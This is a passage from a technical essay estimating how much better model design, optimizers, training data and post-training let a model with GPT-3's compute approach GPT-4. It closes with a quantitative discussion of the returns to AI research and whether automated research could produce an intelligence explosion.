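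An influential 2022 study had found that mixture-of-experts loses its advantage in large models. Both teams attribute that result to training every model on the same amount of text. A sparse model should be smaller and train on more tokens than a dense one with the same compute, so a fixed dataset leaves it undertrained. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, found that the best models used about 20 percent of their parameters for each token, far more than the 5 percent in Ant Group's sparse model. They held total size fixed, which makes sense if memory is scarce, but a developer limited only by FLOP can add parameters without using more of them for each token.

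It is less certain whether the saving keeps growing with scale. Forethought takes both sets of fitted curves as evidence that it does, but a theoretical study, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes conditions in which extra experts change a scaling law's constants but not its exponents.

### How much GPT-4's design left to gain

The formula from Tian and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far the newer designs have moved beyond GPT-4's. With A for the share of experts in use and G for how finely the design divides them, it is

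saving over dense = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.0167 (log₂G)²).

These logarithm bases reproduce the team's prediction for 10²² FLOP. For GPT-4, A is 2/16, or 12.5 percent. If its experts had the conventional width, G is 0.5.

| Design | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted saving over a dense model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's reported design | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 |
| GPT-4's reported design | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2.3 |
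| 3.4 percent of experts in use, G = 12 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 9.8 |
| 2 percent of experts in use, G = 12 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 12.6 |

The newer design's 9.8-fold saving should be compared with the 3.0-fold saving from GPT-4's design at GPT-4's own scale. On that basis, the newer design narrows the gap by a factor of 3.3, from 67 to about 20. The sparser version narrows it by a factor of 4.2. Dividing 9.8 by 2.3 would overstate the newer design's gain as 4.3, because 2.3 is too low for what GPT-4's design saved at that scale.

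Those figures apply the formula to a run about 30 times larger than the one used to test it, and to coarser experts than current designs use. The curves from Krajewski and colleagues suggest the figures are at least reasonable. In that formula, dividing each expert into 16 reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.1, before counting any benefit of using a smaller share of the experts. So even a design that needs far less compute than a dense model may not need far less than GPT-4.

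### The Muon optimizer

For years, almost every developer trained language models with AdamW, which sets the step for each parameter using only that parameter's recent gradients. Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon.

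The best-known figure is a twofold saving, from a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues cited in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). *Muon* (2025) also reports reaching the same loss with 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute. More careful comparisons have found smaller savings. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) measured a 1.4-fold saving, which shrinks quickly in larger models unless the developer adjusts two training settings together. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found a 1.55-fold saving for Muon (interval 1.49 to 1.63) and 2.01-fold for a modified version. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports the smallest saving, 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens, or 1.1- to 1.2-fold.

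*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted a separate loss formula to each optimizer and concluded that AdamW would overtake Muon by 7 billion parameters, at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. The predicted losses at that size are 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon, a difference smaller than the error of either fit (0.003 and 0.005). For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes about GPT-3's compute, the same formulas predict that Muon's loss would be 0.02 lower than AdamW's. Both extrapolations are weak evidence, and the use of Muon in several very large runs is better evidence that it still helps at scale.

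In the newest comparison, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests with equal training data. Results were mixed with equal training time, and AdamW was ahead on language models because Muon's own calculations took over half of the time. The models were small, though. A large run processes far more text in each step, so those calculations should make up a much smaller share of the work. A gain of about 1.4 is a reasonable central estimate.

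### Changes to attention

Most published changes to attention save memory or let models process longer texts. These changes matter a great deal to companies that run the models, but they don't necessarily lower the training compute needed to reach a given loss.

Canon layers are an exception. They give each token a weighted mix of its own signal and those of the three tokens before it, so attention doesn't have to handle such short connections. They increase the parameter count by at most 0.15 percent. Allen-Zhu tested them in transformers of up to 8 billion parameters in a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's best MMLU score with about 30 percent fewer tokens, a 1.4-fold saving.

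That run used about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 15 percent of GPT-3's compute, which makes it one of the few controlled tests of a model design anywhere near GPT-3's scale. It measured exam scores, though, so the compute saving measured by loss may differ. The Canon model also matched Meta's Llama 3.1-8B with a fifteenth of the training tokens, but most of that difference didn't come from the design, since the ordinary transformer trained on the same text scored less than a point lower.

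Allen-Zhu's smaller runs help explain why researchers disagree about new designs. When models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens, random variation almost completely hid the benefit of Canon layers. Benchmark scores can also hide a serious weakness. Several designs that replace attention with a running memory that needs less compute matched or beat transformers on standard tests, yet they couldn't reliably retrieve a birth year from 500 tokens of text. Counting those scores as an efficiency gain would ignore the loss of something GPT-4 can do easily.

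### The dispute over untested methods

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that all changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's correction, have reduced the training compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Byrnes allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the small changes in Gundlach's study and 2 for methods the study left out, which multiply to at most 9. Byrnes first estimated a total of 3 to 5 and raised it after readers objected.

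One reader replied that Gundlach's team had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. They listed methods from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, including 256 small experts per layer, a new way of spreading work among them, training the model to predict several tokens ahead, and a version of Muon that kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. A researcher on Gundlach's team answered that many of these were important but came after the period the paper covers.

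The reply is right that the study can't set a limit on progress since 2023. But only one of the listed methods, Muon, came with a figure for its savings, a factor of about 2. Several others extend the length of text a model can handle or belong to post-training. Some of the methods overlap, and small improvements have already turned out to save less in combination than their separate savings would suggest.

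The reader also pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, which needed about a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. None of the three used distillation, and no published method explains the gap. Byrnes suggested that better training text was the likely cause. Gopher's training data included 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much book text as the data used for the other two. Unpublished know-how at DeepMind could also explain the gap. Gopher is the oldest of the three, so it is odd evidence for algorithmic progress over time, but it shows how much two developers' results can differ at the same compute.

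The reader won the argument about hardware. The first version of the essay had allowed for a gain of up to 20-fold from using the chips better through engineering. The reader responded by listing the share of peak speed that large runs had achieved.

| Training run | Year | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (one chip) | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% |
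| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

The best figure is less than twice the worst. Byrnes rewrote the passage and now argues that engineers have to keep improving their software just to hold utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. None of this work counts towards the 67.

### The total at GPT-3's compute

The table below counts only gains over GPT-4's probable recipe. The low column assumes finer experts and Canon layers do not help, and the high column uses the most favourable measurement of each method.

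| Improvement | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller experts, with a smaller share in use | 1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Muon | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Canon layers | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Older small components, if GPT-4 lacked them | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Product | 1.1 | 6.5 | 15 |

The product may be too high, because nobody has published a test of all these methods together at this scale. In the comparison with the LSTM, the measured gain was about two-thirds of the predicted one on a logarithmic scale. The same discount would cut the middle estimate from 6.5 to 3.5 and the high one from 15 to about 6. Methods that no one has measured could also raise the product. If they were worth another factor of 2, the middle estimate would rise to 13 and the high one to 30.

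All of these totals are below the 67-fold gain needed to match GPT-4 on GPT-3's compute. In the Chinchilla formula, a 6.5-fold gain lowers the loss at GPT-3's compute from 1.954 to 1.888, and a 15-fold gain lowers it to 1.864, compared with 1.830 for GPT-4. A developer who combined the published designs and optimizers with text like GPT-4's would most likely end up with a worse base model than GPT-4's at that compute. In the middle case, a 6.5-fold gain, better text would have to reduce the compute needed by roughly another factor of 10 to match GPT-4.

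The answer to the loss version of the question can still differ for particular kinds of text. Magic's base model roughly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model on code, research papers and mathematics problems with about a sixtieth of the compute. The DeepSeek model already uses Muon and mixture-of-experts, so the methods in the table can't explain much of that difference. Magic must have had better training text, text closer to the test passages, or methods it hasn't published. Its result makes it likely that the answer to the loss version is yes for those three kinds of text, but for ordinary prose, published improvements in model design and optimizers aren't enough.

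## Adding up improvements in data and post-training

Newer designs and optimizers leave a gap of about a factor of 10, which better training text and post-training would have to close. These probably supply much more than that in competition mathematics and about that much on science questions, but they fall well short for ordinary prose and fiction.

### How developers choose training text

The best documented example is very close to GPT-3's compute. The Allen Institute for AI trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5.93 trillion tokens, which took

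6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.93 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP,

or four-fifths of what GPT-3 took. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the training text and counted the web pages that remained after each step.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules remove spam, very short pages and other languages | 38.8 billion |
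| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Cutting out passages that many pages repeat | 9.7 billion |
| Selecting by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

Only one page in 80 reached the model. Copies waste compute because the model learns little from reading the same page dozens of times.

In the last step, a small classifier scored every page. The researchers trained it with helpful answers and chatbot conversations as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. They then sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each, and repeated the best pages more often. Other developers define quality differently. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), the developers kept only the quarter of FineWeb-Edu that its classifier rated most educational. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much each sample would improve the skills the developer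 wants.

Developers must also decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary web text to use. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) trains many tiny models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts test results from the proportions, and chooses the mixture with the best predicted results. Each tiny model for Olmo 3 had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. Training even 320 of them would take less than 0.1 percent of GPT-3's compute. The final mixture included the mathematical web pages about four and a half times over, but only about half of the ordinary web text.

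In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, the best data mixture needed a third of the training to match one that weighted each source by its size. OpenAI was already favouring some sources when it trained GPT-3, so a better mixture would have reduced GPT-4's training by a smaller factor.

Finally, developers train on their best text last, in a stage called mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as further training on a smaller, better collection while each training step gets smaller. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the total, and included mathematics, code, questions with answers and examples of long reasoning.

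### The same model on different text

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Nvidia, compared web collections by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. Each training run used about 15 percent of GPT-3's compute. The models differed in 73 percent of their training text and shared the rest.

| Web collection | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 53.2 |
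| DCLM | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all of it | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ, the best part | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Comparing DCLM with FineWeb-Edu is the cleaner test of selection because both consist of web pages that people wrote, whereas a 12-billion-parameter model wrote nearly half of Nemotron-CC-HQ from web pages. The model-written text consists of questions and answers, some of them multiple choice like MMLU's.

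Strict selection can leave too little text. FineWeb-Edu has about 0.2 trillion distinct tokens, and repeating text more than about four times brings little benefit. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 7.5 trillion tokens to use up GPT-3's compute. Four passes through Nemotron-CC-HQ would supply 4.4 trillion, enough for a model with 12 billion active parameters. A smaller model needs more tokens to use the same compute, so its developer has to include some lower-quality text.

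### Turning a score difference into an efficiency gain

To express a better score as an efficiency gain, researchers ask how much more compute the weaker method would need to reach it. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute,

efficiency gain = 10^(score difference ÷ points gained per tenfold increase in compute).

Su and colleagues tested only one size, so the points per tenfold increase have to come from elsewhere. Allen-Zhu trained ordinary transformers of two sizes on the same trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC. The one with 1.3 billion parameters scored 44.5 on MMLU and the one with 8 billion scored 60.6. About 6.2 times the compute therefore added 16.1 points, or 20.4 points per tenfold increase. On that basis, DCLM's lead of 10.5 points over FineWeb-Edu is worth a factor of

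10^(10.5 ÷ 20.4) ≈ 3.3,

and Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead over DCLM is worth another 1.9.

The estimate depends heavily on how the extra compute is used. Allen-Zhu also trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on twice as much text, which raised its MMLU score by only one point. At that rate, Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead over DCLM would equal a nearly 50-fold increase in compute. The lower figure is more sensible, because a developer with more compute would also train a larger model.

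Careful tuning can also be mistaken for better data. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher on the ten tests than Nvidia's, which was trained on the same text with the same budget. That gap is almost as large as Nemotron-CC-HQ's 3.1-point lead over DCLM.

### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should count data separately from algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its larger and better-chosen training data. The contribution of data is easy to miss because no company released a model of GPT-4's size trained on text like GPT-3's, which would have been much worse than GPT-4. Companies also spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the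 yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of human-labelled data, at around $1 billion each.

Millidge mostly uses "high quality" to mean text that resembles the tasks developers care about, including the benchmarks. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests this ability. If Millidge is right, much of the efficiency gain from data applies only to the tasks developers had in mind.

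Millidge admitted that the essay rested on experience and offered little detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han later ran a small version of that experiment and found a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes between 2019 and 2025. The newest recipe on the newest data gained about 15-fold over the oldest pair in those six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two figures. The gains from data and model design therefore overlap and can't simply be multiplied.

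The experiment supports Millidge's case for small models on tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning. It left out synthetic data and new writing by experts, so it may understate how much data contributed. In Epoch AI's February essay, Anson Ho found Millidge's case plausible but wasn't convinced that the numbers add up, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

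### What the Gopher comparison shows

Byrnes and the reader who disputed his essay both cited Gopher's tenfold lead over two newer model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, as evidence. The reader took it as proof that large savings don't require distillation or synthetic data, while Byrnes attributed it to DeepMind's training text. Gopher had this lead even though DeepMind followed Kaplan's inefficient split between parameters and text, while Cerebras-GPT used Chinchilla's.

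Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, an open collection that includes many patents, legal opinions and research papers. Patel and Han found that small models trained on the Pile did worse on everyday multiple-choice tests than models trained on OpenWebText, an older and much smaller collection of web pages. That favours Byrnes's explanation, although Patel and Han expect the Pile to give better results than OpenWebText in larger runs. Training Gopher's design on the Pile would show how much of the gap came from data, but DeepMind never published such a run.

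### When filtering stops helping

A large enough model may not need filtered text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on small random samples of Common Crawl, with and without filtering. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss with the unfiltered text than with any of five filtered versions. Adding pages with their words in random order also helped if the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

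The filters did worse because they removed text that a large model could still learn from. The whole of Common Crawl has about 240 trillion tokens, so it would take far more compute to run out of text. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered text would become better than using one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, 3 million times GPT-3's compute. They say filtering should still matter when compute is scarce, as it is here.

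The finding is still a reason for caution about small experiments. Patel and Han measured the gain from data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where a model has little capacity to spare for junk data, and the gain may be smaller at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. But Nvidia's comparison still found large differences at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, so most of the gain probably remains at that larger scale.

Any estimate of how much better today's training text is than GPT-4's is mostly guesswork, because OpenAI never described what it used. In Patel and Han's experiment, public collections improved about 1.5-fold a year, which compounds to 3.4-fold from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's text in 2022 was probably better than the best public text, and private collections are probably still better than public ones. A factor of 3 is a reasonable middle estimate for broad tests, with a range from 1 to 6.

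### The steps of post-training

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the base model to predict the answers, much as in pre-training.

Next, the model learns from preferences. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request. In the older method, a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

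probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs of answers themselves.

The third step is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes attempts that score above the problem's average more likely and attempts below it less likely, weighting each by its score minus the average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

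This last step can take a lot of compute. Ettinger and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter model for 21 days on 224 chips, using about 11 percent as many chip-hours as they used for the base model.

### Gains from single techniques before reasoning models

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used published results to estimate how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement as each post-training technique. Most techniques they could measure were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and several were worth more than 20-fold.

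| Technique | Gain | Where it appeared | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a few solved examples | over 26 | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | Many tests | 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search and other tools | over 20 | Facts, mathematics, dates | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 | A mathematics test | 200 times |
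| Instruction tuning and human preferences | over 3,900 | Following instructions | Unchanged |

The single number in the last row can be misleading, because the same training produced a gain of more than 130-fold on some other language tests and no gain on many more. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that post-training barely changed GPT-4's average exam score.

Little of this counts towards the 67-fold gap, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on human preferences, given it solved examples on MMLU and had it reason step by step on GSM-8K.

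### The gain from reasoning models

GPT-4 had none of the newer training for long reasoning, so that gain does count. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. They used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. On GPQA, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's actual training compute. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, the estimated multiples ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

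Only part of that gain comes from training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, or roughly threefold each if the total gain is tenfold. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

The gain is largest where a program can check the answer. The version of Claude with the most thinking time gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models showed little or no visible improvement at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing and editing.

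Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning problems where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

### Reinforcement learning on small models without a teacher

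Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 40.0 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems, and 1.4 percent of a set of LeetCode programming problems. If every problem in a set were equally hard, eight attempts would include at least one right answer 98 percent of the time on MATH but only 11 percent on LeetCode. A developer could therefore start reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems but would need easier programming problems first.

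Some evidence suggests that post-training has limited benefits for small models. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning on small models levels off much lower than on larger ones and doesn't teach a wide enough range of behaviours, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. Allen-Zhu argues that post-training mostly sharpens skills the base model already has. After training on a trillion tokens, even 8-billion-parameter models couldn't reliably combine two simple facts about birth years without writing out the steps. However, reasoning training teaches models to write out the steps, so that failure is less serious here than it looks.

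Reported successes also need checking, because most open experiments start from models whose training data is secret. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if the base model has already seen the test problems, random rewards can raise its score as much as correct ones. So they applied reinforcement learning directly to their own 7-billion-parameter base model, using problems they had checked for overlap with its training text.

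Even that model doesn't meet the strict version of the question. The classifier used to select its web pages was trained partly on conversations with ChatGPT, and its mid-training text included examples of long reasoning that probably came from larger models. A small model trained without a teacher model could probably still beat GPT-4 at competition mathematics, but it is much less likely to match gpt-oss-20b.

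### Which tasks go past GPT-4

The table combines the middle estimates. Multiplying a factor of 6.5 for model design by a factor of 3 for data gives 19.5, but the overlap that Patel and Han measured would reduce that to about 8.3. Post-training is worth a factor of about 10 on science questions and, based on the Claude results, about 40 in competition mathematics.

The MMLU estimate comes from gpt-oss-20b, which scores 80.4 percent at low reasoning effort and 85.3 percent at high effort. On an S-shaped curve through GPT-3's and GPT-4's scores, that increase is equivalent to about doubling the compute. If the reasoning training is equivalent to another doubling, the total is a factor of 4.

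| Task | Design and data | Post-training | Total | Total without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary prose | 6.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Writing fiction | 8.3 | 1 | 8.3 | 20 |
| Broad exams (MMLU) | 8.3 | 4 | 33 | 78 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.3 | 10 | 83 | 195 |
| Competition mathematics | 8.3 | 40 | 330 | 780 |

A total above 67 means a run with GPT-3's compute should beat GPT-4 on that task. The total is well above 67 for competition mathematics and slightly above it for science, but too close to 67 on MMLU to tell which model would do better. The total for programming is probably near that for mathematics, since programming answers are also easy to check. The total for factual recall would be below 67, because better methods have hardly improved recall at a given model size.

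These totals are rough, and the reasoning gain alone could be anywhere from 1 to 100. But gpt-oss-20b's results follow the same order. It beats GPT-4 by a huge margin in mathematics and a clear margin in science, and nearly ties with it on MMLU.

The Olmo 3 models are a useful check because their data is public. The 7-billion-parameter base model averages about 68 percent across MMLU's four subject groups, a little over halfway from GPT-3's score to GPT-4's. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scores 86.4 percent on MMLU, the same as GPT-4, and 57.5 percent on GPQA. Training its base model took about 3.5 times GPT-3's compute. Both models are dense transformers, and a mixture-of-experts design is predicted to cut training compute by a factor of 9.8. If it achieved even half that factor, the same data and post-training could match GPT-4 on MMLU within GPT-3's compute.

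## Forecasting progress when compute stops growing

A model trained with GPT-3's compute can now beat GPT-4 in mathematics and science and roughly match it on broad exams. The same ratio may not apply to the largest models, such as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods did improve 67-fold again, a run of that size would achieve what takes 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, and the leading companies could keep advancing quickly without buying more chips.

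The largest models already use today's methods, so the next 67-fold gain has to come from methods that developers haven't adopted yet. Those methods have to work in the largest runs as well as in small ones, and they can't depend on learning from a better model, because none exists. Researchers also have to keep finding them after compute has stopped growing.

### Whether gains carry over to the largest runs

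Some methods save more compute in larger runs. Ant Group's formula for mixture-of-experts models predicts that a model using 3.4 percent of its experts needs 9.8 times less compute than a dense model at GPT-3's training compute, and about 20 times less at GPT-4.5's. The formula was tested only on much smaller runs. Filtering web pages, by contrast, may help less in larger runs.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training on human preferences and training for long reasoning probably help more at large scale. Both might have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, but they became very important for models of GPT-4's size and above. A gain measured at GPT-3's compute could therefore be larger or smaller than the gain in the largest runs, depending on the method.

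The gains from larger teachers don't carry over. The developer of the world's best model can still use reinforcement learning without a teacher, which works in mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that in fields such as biology, the feedback may have to come from real experiments, which are slower and more expensive. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

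### Returns to software research

Continued algorithmic progress would depend partly on whether humans or AI systems do the research. With human researchers and a fixed stock of chips, progress would probably slow, because researchers would find the easiest improvements first. If AI systems did the research, each improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which could find the next improvement sooner. A software intelligence explosion would happen if this feedback were strong enough to make progress accelerate.

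Researchers usually describe the strength of the feedback with a number *r*, the returns to software research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^*r*. Each doubling of effort therefore doubles efficiency if *r* = 1 and quadruples it if *r* = 2.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that the number of AI researchers the chips can run rises in proportion to efficiency, and that nothing else limits their progress. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce has grown by a factor of 2^r, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take the times shown below.

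| Doubling of total effort | Months needed, r = 1.5 | Efficiency afterwards | Months needed, r = 0.5 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2.8 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Second | 8.5 | 8 | 17 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 23 | 24 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 64 | 34 | 4 |
| Fifth | 3 | 181 | 48 | 5.7 |

A 67-fold gain takes 31 months at r = 1.5, about six years at r = 1, where progress stays steady, and 159 years at r = 0.5. For r = 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, which can't happen because experiments take time however many researchers are waiting for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

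### Estimating r from past progress

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, then

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth in research effort).

r is above 1 when efficiency has grown faster than effort. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If staff numbers are a good measure of effort, any efficiency gain above 2.4-fold a year puts r above 1. Gundlach's estimates for matching GPT-2, 1.6-fold and 2.2-fold a year, are lower than that, while the estimates based on published losses and benchmark scores are higher.

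Many calculations of r assume a 3-fold gain per year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that this is probably too low, and Epoch AI's essay says that replacing it with 10-fold should raise the estimates several-fold. By this formula, the estimates would only about double, because ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3.

Research also takes compute for experiments. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, and they use that share to set how much research depends on each input:

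research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3).

With compute fixed, ten times as many AI researchers would then produce only 10^(1/3), or 2.2, times as much research. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, so by this formula its research effort grew 3.2-fold a year. If efficiency rose 3-fold a year, r is 0.96. Once compute stops growing, better AI can increase only the labour part of the formula, so the effective r falls to a third of that, or 0.32.

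| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if only staff matter | Effective r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 20-fold | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The value in the last column would reach 1 only if efficiency grew about 30-fold a year, which is faster than almost all of the published estimates. The formula may exaggerate the problem, since a good researcher can get more out of each experiment, and AI researchers might become much better at this than people. It could also understate the problem, because if experiments and researchers can't replace each other at all, extra researchers don't help once all the chips are in use.

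The measures of effort are incomplete. Ho and Whitfill also tried counting published papers on language models, but that leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as "residual connections", which came from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research they read and use. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the measured effort, the true r is higher.

### Why scale dependence could cut either way

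The calculation also assumes that every gain in efficiency came from research. If some methods save more compute in larger runs, part of the gain came from making runs larger, and that part would stop once runs stopped growing.

Forethought compares two figures from the earlier version of Gundlach's study of pre-training. With training runs growing as they did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same methods would have given only a 155-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year. After adjusting for recent staff growth, r is 1.4 with growing compute and 0.7 with fixed compute. The later version of the study has a much lower total, so this comparison may overstate the difference. But most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer, which can't happen again.

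That makes an explosion look less likely, but Forethought argues that scale dependence also makes the past a worse guide to the future. If each increase in compute makes a new set of methods useful, researchers with runs of 10³² FLOP might find many that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷. A method that gives a factor of 3 today might give a factor of 100 at that scale, which would make it much easier to spot. An explosion that failed with today's compute could then succeed with more.

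I think the case for a lower r is better supported because it rests on measured curves, though only for small models. The case that more methods become available at larger scales rests mostly on analogy. Forethought's analogy is the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things no other primate's can.

### Two recent assessments

Chan and Winter's co-authors on the September 2026 paper include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and colleagues start from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

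Of the obstacles the paper considers, compute is the most serious. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data are evidence against an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't think anyone knows whether experiments have to. Small experiments may reveal little about large runs, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones and could get better at it. Training runs can also take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of models can build the next, although developers can keep improving a single model through post-training.

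Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. By Anthropic's count, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model published in October by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, separates AI's capability from its efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. The standard calculation instead treats a large enough crowd of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. In Tadepalli's model, capability and efficiency have separate returns, and an intelligence explosion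 requires both returns to be above 1.

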